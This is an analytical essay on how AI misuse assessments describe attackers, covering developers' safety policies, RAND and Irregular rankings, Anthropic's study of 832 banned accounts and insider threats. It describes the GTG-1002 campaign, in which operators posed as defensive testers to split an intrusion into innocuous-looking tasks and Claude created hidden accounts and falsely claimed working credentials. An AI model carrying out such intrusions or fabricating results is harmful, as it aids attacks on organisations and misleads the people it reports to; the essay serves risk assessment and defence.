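# Attacker types that standard AI misuse assessments leave out

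## How AI misuse assessments describe attackers

An AI misuse assessment is a study of whether people could use an AI system to cause serious harm and how much the system would help them. AI developers carry out these assessments before releasing a model, and government institutes and independent researchers run their own. The harms that receive the most attention are cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Every assessment needs a description of the attacker, because a model that would greatly improve a beginner's chances may offer a specialist nothing new. Assessments usually rank attackers by skill and resources, from novices to experts to states.

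In a typical trial from March 2026, researchers from the data company Scale AI, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the University of Oxford and the University of California, Berkeley gave novices a series of tasks that test biosecurity knowledge. Some could use several leading language models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, while the others had standard internet search. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, reports that the novices with the models were about four times as accurate. The attacker in this trial is a person without specialist training who has a computer and access to commercial models. The fourfold difference applies only to beginners taking a test. A trained virologist might have gained far less from the same models, or might have gained something that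 a knowledge test cannot measure.

### Basic terms

A threat model is an explicit description of who might cause a harm, with what means, by what steps and against whom. The threat actor is the person, group, organisation or system that might cause the harm. In the March trial, the threat actor is the novice. A full threat model would also have to explain how the novice gets from correct answers to materials, a laboratory and a working weapon, but the trial stops well before that point. A skill-tiered profile is a description that ranks actors by skill and resources.

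Uplift is how much more an actor can achieve with an AI system than without it. Knowledge uplift comes from information, explanation or advice that the person must still carry out, and this is what the novices received. Execution uplift comes from an AI system that carries out the steps itself. A hacker who hands a whole intrusion to an agent (an AI system that uses tools to take a series of actions towards a goal) receives execution uplift, and may not learn how to do any of it.

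Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to what people can already do with existing tools. Unlike uplift, which concerns one actor, it concerns the world into which the model is released. Both depend on a baseline, and the choice of baseline can determine the result. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on the most severe risks, measures help with biological and chemical weapons against the tools available in 2021. If a new model gives a novice the same help as a freely downloadable model, its uplift may be large by that baseline, but its marginal risk today is close to zero. A separate clause lets OpenAI relax its own safeguards when another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI must judge that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the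 other developer.

Elicitation is the effort testers or attackers make to get the most out of a model through prompting, tools or further training. It matters because a model's failure at a task may come from a weak prompt. In *The PPOu Framework*, Goldstein and Sastry (2024) call this the capability elicitation problem and cite a finding that starting a prompt with "Take a deep breath" improved performance. In the October 2024 entry of its public record of safety policy changes, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, including best-of-N, where the tester takes several answers and keeps the best, and prompts that have the model reason in steps. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models as a result.

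A capability threshold is a level of model capability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. Developers publish their thresholds in frontier safety policies, which became common after the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024. OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm, and a model at the Critical level opens an unprecedented route. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

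### How an attacker profile shapes a result

An attacker profile first determines who takes part in a test. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Anthropic, in the version of its policy that Zhang quotes, gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example, and the Emirati company G42 describes a person with only introductory biology experience. A mechanical engineer fits Anthropic's description but perhaps not G42's. Two laboratories could therefore both announce results about novices after testing quite different people. Zhang cites work by the research institute RAND, which found that small differences in participants' expertise, resources and circumstances can have large and unexpected effects on their performance.

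Many assessments have no human participants. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, consists of 322 questions about laboratory scenarios. Virologists with doctoral training wrote the questions, and the model answers them alone. Such a test still rests on the assumption that an attacker would know which questions to ask and could act on the answers. Because writing these questions takes expertise, the score may overstate how much the model would help a beginner, though it is probably a better guide to how much it would help someone who already works in a laboratory.

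OpenAI's evaluators try to approximate everything that the adversary in the threat model could extract from a model. They use the strongest settings, a variant of the model that rarely refuses, and the best available scaffolding, which is the code and tools around a model that let it act in many steps. If OpenAI plans to release the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the evaluators should also fine-tune the model, since outsiders could do the same. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what an adversary could extract, because scaffolding keeps improving after the test.

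Deciding which attacker to test for includes deciding how much time and money that attacker has. The coding company Magic describes an attacker with the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate, who spends three months and $1 million on computing power. An evaluator who spends an afternoon and a few hundred dollars testing the model has tested for an attacker with far fewer resources.

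The number of attempts can change a result more than any of this. Evaluators often report pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k tries. If a model has a 2% chance of solving a task on each independent try, its chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − 0.98^k, or about 10% for five tries and 87% for a hundred. Evaluators who choose different values of k could therefore disagree about whether the same model is incapable or dangerous. Zhang asks whether pass@5 or pass@100 better matches the time and money that an actor can sustain, and finds that many policies give no basis for choosing. Much depends on how far a failure sets the actor back and how easily they can detect it. A hacker with a practice copy of the target can discard 99 failed exploits and see at once that the hundredth works. A person who follows a faulty laboratory protocol may lose weeks and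 materials, and may not notice that anything went wrong.

Assessors also have to define success. Goldstein and Sastry separate plausibility, which requires only that a system can do the harmful task once, from performance, which concerns how well it does the task and at what cost compared with other methods. A single success might satisfy a tester who has a state in mind, because a state has the resources to make many attempts and sort through the results. For a lone novice, reliability matters more. OpenAI's biological thresholds define success for a novice as creating a known threat and for an expert as developing a new one. The scale of harm that counts as severe also varies. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, a severe harm can begin at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A group that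 could kill sixty people but not thousands falls within the scope of that document but below the threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

Once a model reaches High capability in biology, OpenAI requires defences against misuse and protection of the model's weights before it releases the model externally. At the Critical level, it commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. To justify a release, OpenAI's staff can argue that attackers cannot get past the model's refusals, that monitoring will catch them in time, or that the people with access will not misuse the model. How strong each argument is depends on the attacker. For example, monitoring that quickly catches a beginner's clumsy requests may miss a team that spreads its work over many accounts.

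Anthropic's commitments have a similar structure. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company will keep at least its "ASL-3" protections in place for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds. These protections include classifiers that guard the model, access controls and security controls. Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the scope of the security controls in May 2025, so those controls do not have to stop them.

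### The attackers in developers' safety policies

Zhang collected the phrases that describe attackers in twelve developers' frontier safety policies, as of 21 April 2026. The survey covers cyberattacks and the four weapon types. The table gives a selection, with the date of each policy version Zhang used.

| Developer and policy date | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Cyberattacks |
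|---|---|---|
| Amazon, February 2025 | "a non-subject matter expert" | "a moderately skilled actor" |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | people with "basic technical backgrounds"; "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | no actor |
| G42, February 2025 | "individual with only introductory biology experience" | "a determined actor" |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "low to medium resourced actors" | "well-resourced state actors" |
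| Magic, July 2024 | "non-expert malicious actor or an expert" | "malicious expert actor"; undergraduate-level actor with three months and $1 million |
| Meta, April 2026 | "low and moderate skill actors"; "a well-resourced group of high-skilled actors" | expert teams, as a measure of difficulty |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | "medium-skilled actor"; expert with a doctorate | "low-skilled actor"; "a well-resourced and expert actor" |
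| OpenAI, April 2025 | "novice"; "an expert"; "terrorists" | "unilateral actors"; "professional hackers" |
| Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia, 2024–2025 | no actor | no actor |

xAI's December 2025 policy apparently doesn't describe an attacker either. That means a third of the developers in the survey describe no attacker, not counting Anthropic, which describes none for cyberattacks.

The existing phrases vary widely in how useful they are to an evaluator. Magic specifies its undergraduate's education, deadline and budget, so a test team could reproduce him. "Terrorists" indicates a motive but not a level of ability. "Well-resourced" could mean a criminal gang with a few million dollars or a ministry of defence, and Zhang found labels like this with no explanation of where one tier ends and the next begins. When developers do explain skill, they tend to refer to education, and Amazon, Anthropic,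 Magic and Microsoft all use a level of study as an example.

Zhang criticizes several of these developers for also promising realism. Meta wants its evaluators to model competent and motivated adversaries, and Microsoft wants the resources for elicitation to match those available to attackers. Zhang argues that nobody can check whether a test was realistic unless the attacker is specified, and the project proposes six separate attributes as a remedy. The argument is sound, but OpenAI's practice of testing near the upper end partly answers it. If the best elicitation anyone can manage fails to produce a dangerous capability, weaker attackers should fail too. This reasoning covers what the model can do, but not what a particular person could do with its output, which is the main question for biological weapons.

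A blank in the table doesn't necessarily mean that a developer has not described its test participants, because the description may appear in its reports on individual models. The larger gap may be among companies outside the survey, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, which release weights that anyone can download and alter. Zhang notes that such developers have largely not published descriptions of the attackers they have in mind.

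The phrase about expert-backed teams comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect on 2 April. Anthropic revised that threshold in version 3.3, effective 26 May, to "better track the threat model of concern". According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in an independent tracker of companies' terms, the new test is whether the model could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, and its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists the updated threshold among the changes to the policy. By then, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) had been in force since 8 July.

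The revision seems to change the substance of the definition as well as its wording. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. A year later, the example for novel weapons was an expert-backed team. Since May 2026, according to the tracker, the definition has described the specialist whom the model might replace and no longer describes the attacker. An evaluator can now compare the model with top scientists without deciding who would be using it. This is easier to test, but it leaves open whether the user is a government or a group of graduate students with money, who would differ in almost everything else they need for a weapon.

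The table is one version behind for Google DeepMind. The company's announcement of version 3.0 (Google DeepMind, 2025) now includes a notice of version 3.1, which added "Tracked Capability Levels" in certain domains on 17 April 2026. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still dates from April 2025, but Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a rewrite was under way.

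OpenAI's cyber thresholds have never depended on a named type of attacker in the way its biological thresholds do. A model reaches the High level if it removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, also current, has almost the same definition, except that it describes the model as helping "small organizations".

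OpenAI defines its Critical level for cyber by what a model can do without human intervention, and mentions "unilateral actors" only when describing the resulting danger. In *Path to Astra*, from 1 September 2026, OpenAI applied this threshold to its model Astra, judging that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that a second model received the same rating that November. Both ratings are decisions about serious misuse risk, but the definition they rely on does not include the attacker's skill.

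### RAND's capacity levels and Irregular's grid

Outside the developers, two rankings are more detailed than the phrases in the policies. RAND published the first in 2024, in a report on how to protect model weights from theft. A thief who obtains the weights can run the model on his own machines and strip out its safeguards. RAND's authors sorted possible attacks into five levels of operational capacity, which Zhang summarises:

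1. amateurs;
2. professionals who try their luck when an opening appears;
3. organised criminal hacking groups, and insiders;
4. routine operations by institutions with leading abilities in cyberattack, such as the stronger intelligence agencies;
5. the operations that the very best of these institutions treat as most urgent.

Each level is based on estimates of headcount, knowledge, infrastructure, money and time. At level 2, for instance, the attacker is one person who is proficient in information security and has a few weeks, a budget of up to $10,000 and personal equipment. A security team could rehearse against this description much more easily than against "moderately skilled". The levels also rank operations more than people, so an intelligence agency might usually operate at level 4 but move to level 5 when its government wants the weights badly enough.

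Ranking attackers on a single scale requires all five properties to rise together. Level 3, for example, includes both criminal syndicates and insiders, people whose job or contract gives them legitimate access. The two may be about equally hard to stop, but a syndicate has staff and money rather than legitimate access.

In a passage Zhang quotes from version 3.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind argues that the actors who would gain the most help with weapons have low to medium resources, and are therefore unlikely to threaten the model weights at RAND's level 3. If that is right, a developer can protect against weapons misuse without the most expensive security. The company infers an actor's ability to steal the weights from the actor's resources, and this inference holds only for actors who have to break in from outside.

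*Threat Models* (2024), by Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, sets out cyberattack threats in a grid. The rows rank actors by expertise: a non-technical person, a technical non-expert, a niche expert such as a cybercrime organisation, a cybersecurity expert, and a nation state. The columns separate three kinds of uplift. An expertise upgrade lets actors do something they couldn't do before, while a scale upgrade lets them do more of what they already could. Third-party tool creation covers gains that come in the form of a tool, such as an automated attack program.

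In the entries, an expertise upgrade lets a technical non-expert run an attack from beginning to end, and lets a cybercrime organisation take on hardened targets. A scale upgrade lets the same organisation carry out targeted phishing in bulk. A cybersecurity expert becomes able to run an advanced persistent threat, a long and covert intrusion usually associated with states. A state gains new forms of attack or massively expands the operations it already conducts.

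A question like "how much does this model help criminals?" has at least two answers on this grid. An evaluator who measures only whether the model helps people do harder things will miss the criminal who uses it to do the same thing ten thousand times. In the tool column, the attacker may never have used the model, because one person can benefit from an attack program that someone else wrote with an AI system.

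Irregular adds a sixth row to its grid, below the nation state, for the AI model itself. The row's entries are self-improvement and autonomous replication. It fits awkwardly in a ranking of expertise because a model has no fixed place between the beginner and the state, and the concern is that it could act without a human attacker. Irregular evidently still considered the model a source of harm and had nowhere else on the grid to put it.

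### Why developers rank attackers by skill

The most obvious reason to rank attackers by skill on a single scale is convenience. A company can match each level to a set of safeguards, and its leadership can decide whether to release a model without considering a long list of possible attackers. Ranking is also supposed to reduce testing. A safeguard that stops an expert should also stop a novice, so evaluators can test against one level and assume the lower ones are covered.

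The ranking also fits much of what researchers know about the two main harms. Lack of expertise has long been one of the obstacles to making biological weapons, and AI systems now supply some of that expertise. Zhang reports that when OpenAI tested models in August 2025 on practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, the best scored within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. A threshold based on novices focuses on the people for whom such help should make the most difference. The nuclear case supports the same logic. OpenAI tracks nuclear weapons less closely than biological ones, partly because physical barriers, such as access to fissile material, remain however much a person knows.

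Cybersecurity analysts were grading attackers by sophistication before the current AI systems existed. STIX, a standard format in which defenders share information about threats, has seven grades, from "none" to "strategic". AI developers who needed terms for attackers could borrow these, but analysts use them mainly to label attackers for one another, and Zhang points out that they are not a scale for calibrating tests.

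Testability is probably the strongest reason for describing attackers by their level of education. OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if it meets five criteria. One is that evaluators can measure the relevant capability. Another is that the harm is "net new", meaning the threat actor could not have caused it at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021. Both criteria are easier to apply to an attacker whom a laboratory can imitate. A research team can easily imitate a level of education by recruiting biology undergraduates, giving half of them the model and comparing the scores. Goldstein and Sastry write that the likelihood of misuse depends on an actor's intentions as well as on skills and resources. A team can select participants for skill and supply them with resources, but it cannot recruit people who intend mass murder, so the volunteers in an uplift trial represent very little about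 an attacker beyond his abilities.

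## What a skill ranking assumes about attackers

Testing against one skill level and treating the levels below it as covered depends on six premises, which developers' policies mostly leave unstated:

1. All attackers fall on one scale. A loose online collective has no single place on it, because its members may include both a gifted toolmaker and a teenager who only runs the tools.
2. A higher-ranked attacker can do everything that a lower-ranked one can. An insider with modest technical skills is a counterexample, since he can open files that a foreign intelligence service might spend months trying to reach.
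3. Money, organisation and access rise with skill. A police force that buys spyware from a commercial vendor has money and organisation but may employ nobody who could write the software.
4. The attacker is outside the supply chain that brings the model to its users. A dishonest reseller of model access is inside it, and customers' requests pass through the reseller's servers.
5. The attacker intends harm before getting access to the model. An office worker who has used a model for years and then decides to defraud his employer had the access first.
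6. A human chooses each step of the attack. An AI agent that finds its own route to a goal may take harmful steps that nobody chose.

An evaluator who skips skill levels assumes that attackers can be ranked in a single order and that each can do whatever those below can. When a policy says only "expert", readers also have to assume that money, colleagues and credentials come with the expertise. Google DeepMind made a similar assumption when it inferred that actors with few resources are unlikely to steal model weights. The premises about the supply chain, prior intent and human control determine which attackers are ranked, so if one of them is false, the ranking omits some attackers.

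A skill ranking's premises can have exceptions and still hold often enough to be useful for planning. Whether they do is partly an empirical question, and cybersecurity has the most evidence.

### Earlier rankings of cyber attackers

*Generic Threat Profiles* (Duggan, 2005) ranks attackers for Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. It sorts them into six categories and grades each category on seven characteristics: funding, commitment to the goal, stealth, physical access, cyber skills, preparation time and the size of the group's cyber staff. Duggan left out names such as "hacker" and "nation-state" so that users would compare an attacker with the grades instead of relying on a general impression. Category I has the top grade on everything, with hundreds of people and possibly decades to prepare. Category VI is one person with the lowest grade on everything and a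 few weeks to prepare.

Between these extremes, the characteristics don't decline together, even though the table is built as a ranking. Category IV has high cyber skills but low funding and low physical access, while categories II and III, which rank above it, have more funding but only medium skills.

Duggan acknowledges that the table doesn't list every combination. It contains six of the 3,888 possible ones (3⁵ × 4², since five of the characteristics have three grades and the other two have four). Many of the missing combinations would describe nobody, but some describe familiar people. An employee who decides to sabotage his employer's systems works alone, with little money and perhaps little skill, yet has the highest grade of physical access. No row has that profile. Only Category I has high physical access, and Duggan defines such access as something a group obtains, for example by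 getting a member hired or by recruiting someone who already works there. The table also covers only malevolent threats, so it leaves out a person whose intent forms later.

Defenders use rankings like this to decide how well to prepare. In Cyber Prep, a method from the US research non-profit MITRE, an organisation estimates its adversary's level on a five-level scale and sets its target level of preparedness accordingly. For that purpose, it doesn't matter much if two very different attackers share a level, provided they cost about the same to stop.

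*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report on the theft of the techniques and know-how behind AI systems, reuses RAND's five levels of operational capacity. The report states that the third level includes both insiders and criminal syndicates because a robust defence against either requires a comparable investment, although the defences only partly overlap. The level therefore groups attackers by the cost of stopping them. That is a sensible basis for a security budget, but an evaluator who reads the level as a description of skill will be wrong about the insiders, who have much less expertise than the syndicates.

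### Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) provides Anthropic data on how closely the skill of people who misuse AI matches the danger they pose. It covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Guru, Moix and Klein matched the actions in a summary of each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The catalogue groups these methods, called techniques, under 14 tactics, which are aims such as gaining entry or stealing data. The analysis produced 13,873 observations across 482 techniques and all 14 tactics.

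Each account also received an AI Risk Enablement Score from 0 to 100, which is the sum of three components. Guru and colleagues define them as follows:

- Threat, worth up to 35 points, covers how clear the user's intent is, the user's technical sophistication, signals from threat intelligence, and attempts to evade detection.
- Vulnerability, also worth up to 35, covers how far the model could enable the requested harm and how risky the interface is. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the API, through which other software can call the model, score highest because they can automate actions.
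- Impact, worth up to 30, covers actual or potential consequences, as judged by safety classifiers and human investigators.

Claude itself grades the user's technical sophistication from the prompts and the use of tools.

If danger rose steadily with skill, sophistication should rise and fall with the rest of the score. Guru and colleagues removed sophistication from the total, to avoid correlating it with itself, and found a correlation of only 0.28 with what remained. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one. At 0.28, the two share about 8% of their variation (0.28 squared). The number of techniques an account used had a similarly weak correlation of 0.27.

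They also ranked all 832 accounts with and without the sophistication points. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation, which compares orderings, of 0.96, and the top six accounts stayed in the same order. This is not very surprising, because sophistication is one of four ingredients in a component worth 35 of the 100 points, and removing a small part of a sum usually changes the order little. The result does counter the objection that the top accounts ranked highly only because Claude judged their users to be skilled. The correlation of 0.28 is the stronger evidence against ranking by skill.

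Attackers who used the model inside a network they had already entered tended to score higher. Only 54 accounts used Claude for lateral movement (spreading from one compromised machine to others), and they scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Two-thirds of all accounts used Claude to develop malware, but such preparatory work was about as common among the lowest-risk actors as among the highest-risk ones.

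The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues link the rise to more requests for help with live operations, including from actors with low or moderate skill. Account discovery, in which an intruder lists a system's users, became 8.9% more frequent, while developing malware and other attack capabilities became 12% less frequent.

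These findings come from one company's data, and Guru and colleagues selected accounts with enough detail to identify the techniques. A careful professional who revealed little about his purpose is therefore less likely to be among the 832. They acknowledge that better detection may also explain part of the rise from 33% to 56%. If Anthropic's investigators got better at spotting live intrusions during the year, the second half would contain more high-scoring accounts even if attackers had not changed.

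Anthropic also designed the score, and one of its models supplied the skill grades. An expert who writes terse prompts could be graded as a beginner. Random errors of that kind weaken the measured correlation, so the true relationship between skill and risk could be stronger than the study found. But even if the correlation were twice as high, skill would account for less than a third of the variation in the rest of the score.

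The study is best read as evidence about which users Anthropic's investigators and classifiers rated as concerning, and a user's skill was a poor predictor of those ratings. The score doesn't measure uplift in the strict sense, because it doesn't compare what a user did with Claude to what the same user could have done without it. It doesn't measure harm done either, since an account can gain points for potential consequences.

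### Why the score adds its components

Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply threat, vulnerability and impact. This suits a forecast, because an attack causes harm only if somebody attempts it, the attempt succeeds and the result is damaging. If any factor is zero, the expected harm is zero.

Guru and colleagues wanted to identify the users and techniques that most deserve defenders' attention, including cases in which one factor is absent or unclear. In one of their scenarios, an inexperienced user accidentally produces a working exploit that can spread by itself. In another, an attacker has finished his malware but has no known victim. A formula that multiplies the factors would score both cases at zero while a developer could still intervene.

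An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose a hobbyist asks a coding agent to test the security of his home network and ends up with a program that can spread from machine to machine. He doesn't want to harm anyone, so for simplicity he gets no points for threat. A second user is a would-be thief who makes little progress. For the product, each component is divided by its maximum before multiplying, so the highest possible result is 1.

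| Invented user | Threat (of 35) | Vulnerability (of 35) | Impact (of 30) | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist with no harmful intent | 0 | 30 | 20 | 50 | 0 |
| Thief who makes little progress | 25 | 15 | 10 | 50 | 0.10 |

Multiplying the scores ranks the hobbyist no higher than someone who made a harmless request, even though he has the program and could release it by mistake or have it stolen. Adding the scores instead gives him half of the available points.

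The table also shows a drawback of addition, since both users score 50 although only one is trying to hurt anybody. Guru and colleagues accept this and say that their scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed. A developer can tolerate such ties when deciding which accounts to investigate, but not when estimating the expected damage from releasing a model, which would require returning to something like the multiplicative formula.

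The choice of formula also affects how an assessment handles people who form harmful intent later. Multiplying the components gives a score of zero to anyone with no harmful intent on the day of the assessment, whatever he has access to, so nobody has a reason to look at him again. Adding them can still give him a score above zero, which keeps him under consideration in case he changes his mind. It also lets a high score on one property make up for a low score on another, so an unskilled user can score highly if the model does enough of the work. However, the published components don't include the user's existing access to the target, so an employee with the password to a payroll system and a stranger without it could receive the same score for the same requests.

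### GTG-1002

The highest-risk actor in the study was GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. It received the maximum score of 100. According to *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic detected the group's operation in mid-September 2025. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

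Guru and colleagues recorded 30 techniques across 13 tactics for GTG-1002. That is above the median of 16 techniques per account, but dozens of medium-risk actors had comparable profiles and several low-risk actors used more than 30. Sorting the accounts by number of techniques would not have put GTG-1002, the most dangerous one, at the top.

The group's techniques were also ordinary. Anthropic found that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source security testing tools, such as network scanners and password crackers. This seems to be typical of attackers who use AI. Verizon and Anthropic classified such attackers' methods for Verizon's 2026 data breach report, and less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted actions involved uncommon techniques, according to TechTarget.

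GTG-1002 stood out for its scaffolding, a framework the operators built in which Claude broke an attack into small tasks, other instances of Claude carried them out, and the results determined what to do next. The operators claimed to work for cybersecurity firms running defensive tests, and each task looked legitimate in isolation. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent two to six hours logging into a database with stolen credentials, extracting password data, creating a hidden account for later use and sorting the stolen data by intelligence value. The human operator spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the findings and approving what to take.

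Counting techniques does not distinguish a person who works through thirty of them by hand from an agent that chains the same thirty together. Guru and colleagues note that ATT&CK has no entries yet for an agent that runs a whole attack or decides for itself where to go next. Anthropic is discussing possible additions with MITRE.

The campaign only partly contradicts the premise that a human chooses each step. Human operators picked the targets and approved the move from scanning to exploitation, the use of stolen credentials, and the final theft of data. Between those decisions, Claude chose what to probe and which credentials to try. It also made things up, such as claiming to have credentials that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. In November 2025, Anthropic regarded these errors as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

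GTG-1002 is weaker evidence against skill tiers than against counting techniques. A well-resourced, state-sponsored group would come near the top of any ranking by skill and resources, so a conventional ranking would have put the most dangerous actor in roughly the right place. But others have since adopted the same method, which is a problem for the ranking. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), GTG-1002's way of operating has spread to every class of actor the company investigated, including a lone political hacker who used stolen access keys. Anyone can now download frameworks that reproduce much of the scaffolding. Anthropic concludes that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation. The company chose these cases because they were notable and novel, so they show that less skilled actors can run such campaigns,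 but not how many do.

### Whether safety against experts covers everyone else

Someone who defends skill tiers can accept all of this and still argue that testing against experts is enough. An expert with a model can do anything a less skilled person can do with the same model, so if the expert can't cause severe harm, nobody less skilled can either. For this argument to work, the attacker at the top of the ranking must have every ability that the others have. The ranking doesn't have to predict who will attack or how quickly danger rises between levels.

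Let C(a) be the set of harms that actor a could cause with the model. If C(novice) is contained in C(expert), and C(expert) includes no severe harm, then C(novice) includes none either. This inference is valid, but it relies on the assumption that C(novice) is contained in C(expert).

When attackers differ only in skill, beginners will generally fail at any task that experts fail at. An expert can follow any instructions that a beginner can follow, and can also notice when they are wrong. This still applies when attackers have capable agents. An unskilled person may now be able to direct an agent that breaks into a company, but evaluators can give their experts the same agent or a better one. If the experts still fail, the unskilled person probably will too.

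A skill ranking assumes that, with a model's help, a more skilled attacker can cause every harm that a less skilled one can. This assumption fails when the less skilled attacker has unusual access. In an invented case, a team of excellent hackers, with a model's help, tries to enter the control system of a water treatment plant from outside and fails. The evaluators conclude that the model can't help anyone attack the plant. But one of the plant's night-shift operators has a valid login, though little technical training. He doesn't have to break in, and may need only an explanation of equipment that he already controls. If the model provides it, he can cause a harm that the hackers could not.

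The test on experts can also mislead if it measures uplift. An engineer who designs water treatment plants would learn nothing from the model's explanation, so his uplift would be zero, but the same explanation might be the only thing the night-shift operator lacked. A finding of no uplift for experts is therefore compatible with a large uplift for someone less skilled, even before considering access. This is a good reason to test novices separately, as OpenAI's biological thresholds require, but novices recruited for a trial don't normally have the operator's login to a water plant.

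Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found a related limit on what an attacker's rank can predict. They used ratings from AI and security specialists of how feasible various attacks on AI know-how would be at each of RAND's five levels. The specialists considered several attacks feasible even at the lowest level, which RAND describes as roughly one person with a few days and up to $1,000. These included using exposed credentials, exploiting misconfigured systems and obtaining leaks from former employees. Such attacks succeed mainly because of the defender's mistakes. More capable attackers can use them too, so the finding is consistent with the ranking. But when a former employee is willing to talk, the attacker's rank matters much less than whether he knows that person.

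Evaluators who use tiers could give the hackers in the water plant test a login too. That would fix the test, and for some targets it may be the right solution. But the evaluators would then be specifying access separately from skill, which a ranking was supposed to make unnecessary. They would also have to do this for each kind of access, because they would learn little from a test with a water plant login about someone who can approve payments at a bank or download a developer's model weights.

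RAND deals with the same problem by including specific defences against insiders in its security levels. At the third level, a company adds a programme for detecting insider threats alongside measures such as dividing up its network. A company at this level should have some protection against both syndicates and insiders, which attack in different ways. Developers who test a model's capabilities can't cover both just by choosing a more skilled attacker, because more skill doesn't give that attacker an insider's access.

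## Insiders at AI developers

An outsider who wants to steal a file from an AI developer has to get into the network, find the file, gain permission to open it, copy it and leave unnoticed. The early steps require most of the skill described in RAND's levels. An employee who works with the file every day already has that permission and only has to copy the file without arousing suspicion.

An employee with access may also know things an outsider would struggle to find out, such as which project matters most, which manager approves requests without reading them, and how often anyone checks the logs. Employees also have legitimate reasons to use the developer's systems, so a security team has to pick out one harmful download among thousands of ordinary ones. Employees of cloud hosts, covered in the next section, can have similar access.

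Insiders can take model weights or secrets out of the company, use an unreleased or less restricted model inside the company, or tamper with training or safeguards. They can do any of these on their own or for an outsider who has recruited or coerced them.

### Taking weights or secrets out

The clearest case so far involves a former Google software engineer. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft*, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described the chips, network cards and software that Google's data centres use to train and run large AI models. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft.

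Only the trade-secret convictions still stand. In August, the trial judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that the engineer knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). In September, the judge sentenced him to just under a year in prison, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The engineer is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network, the legal news service MLex reports.

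The judge's descriptions of the theft are hard to reconcile. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the August ruling as calling it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", but at sentencing he called it "systematic" and "brazen". Neither description suggests much technical skill. The engineer used his own work access and an ordinary storage account, and the copying went on for about a year. Prosecutors alleged that while he was in China promoting his own company, an intern used his Google identification card to make him appear to be in the office.

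The Department of Justice's account of the verdict mentions no AI tools, so the case is evidence about insiders' access but not about uplift from AI. AI might have mattered more after the theft, because a capable model could explain two thousand pages on supercomputer design to a small company without the specialists to understand and apply them.

The case against a former OpenAI engineer involves AI tools, but no court has tested the allegations. He has pleaded not guilty and is presumed innocent. Prosecutors allege that he hid a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room he had no authority to enter (Department of Justice, *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI's staff found the device on 30 September 2026. Prosecutors charged him in October with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications.

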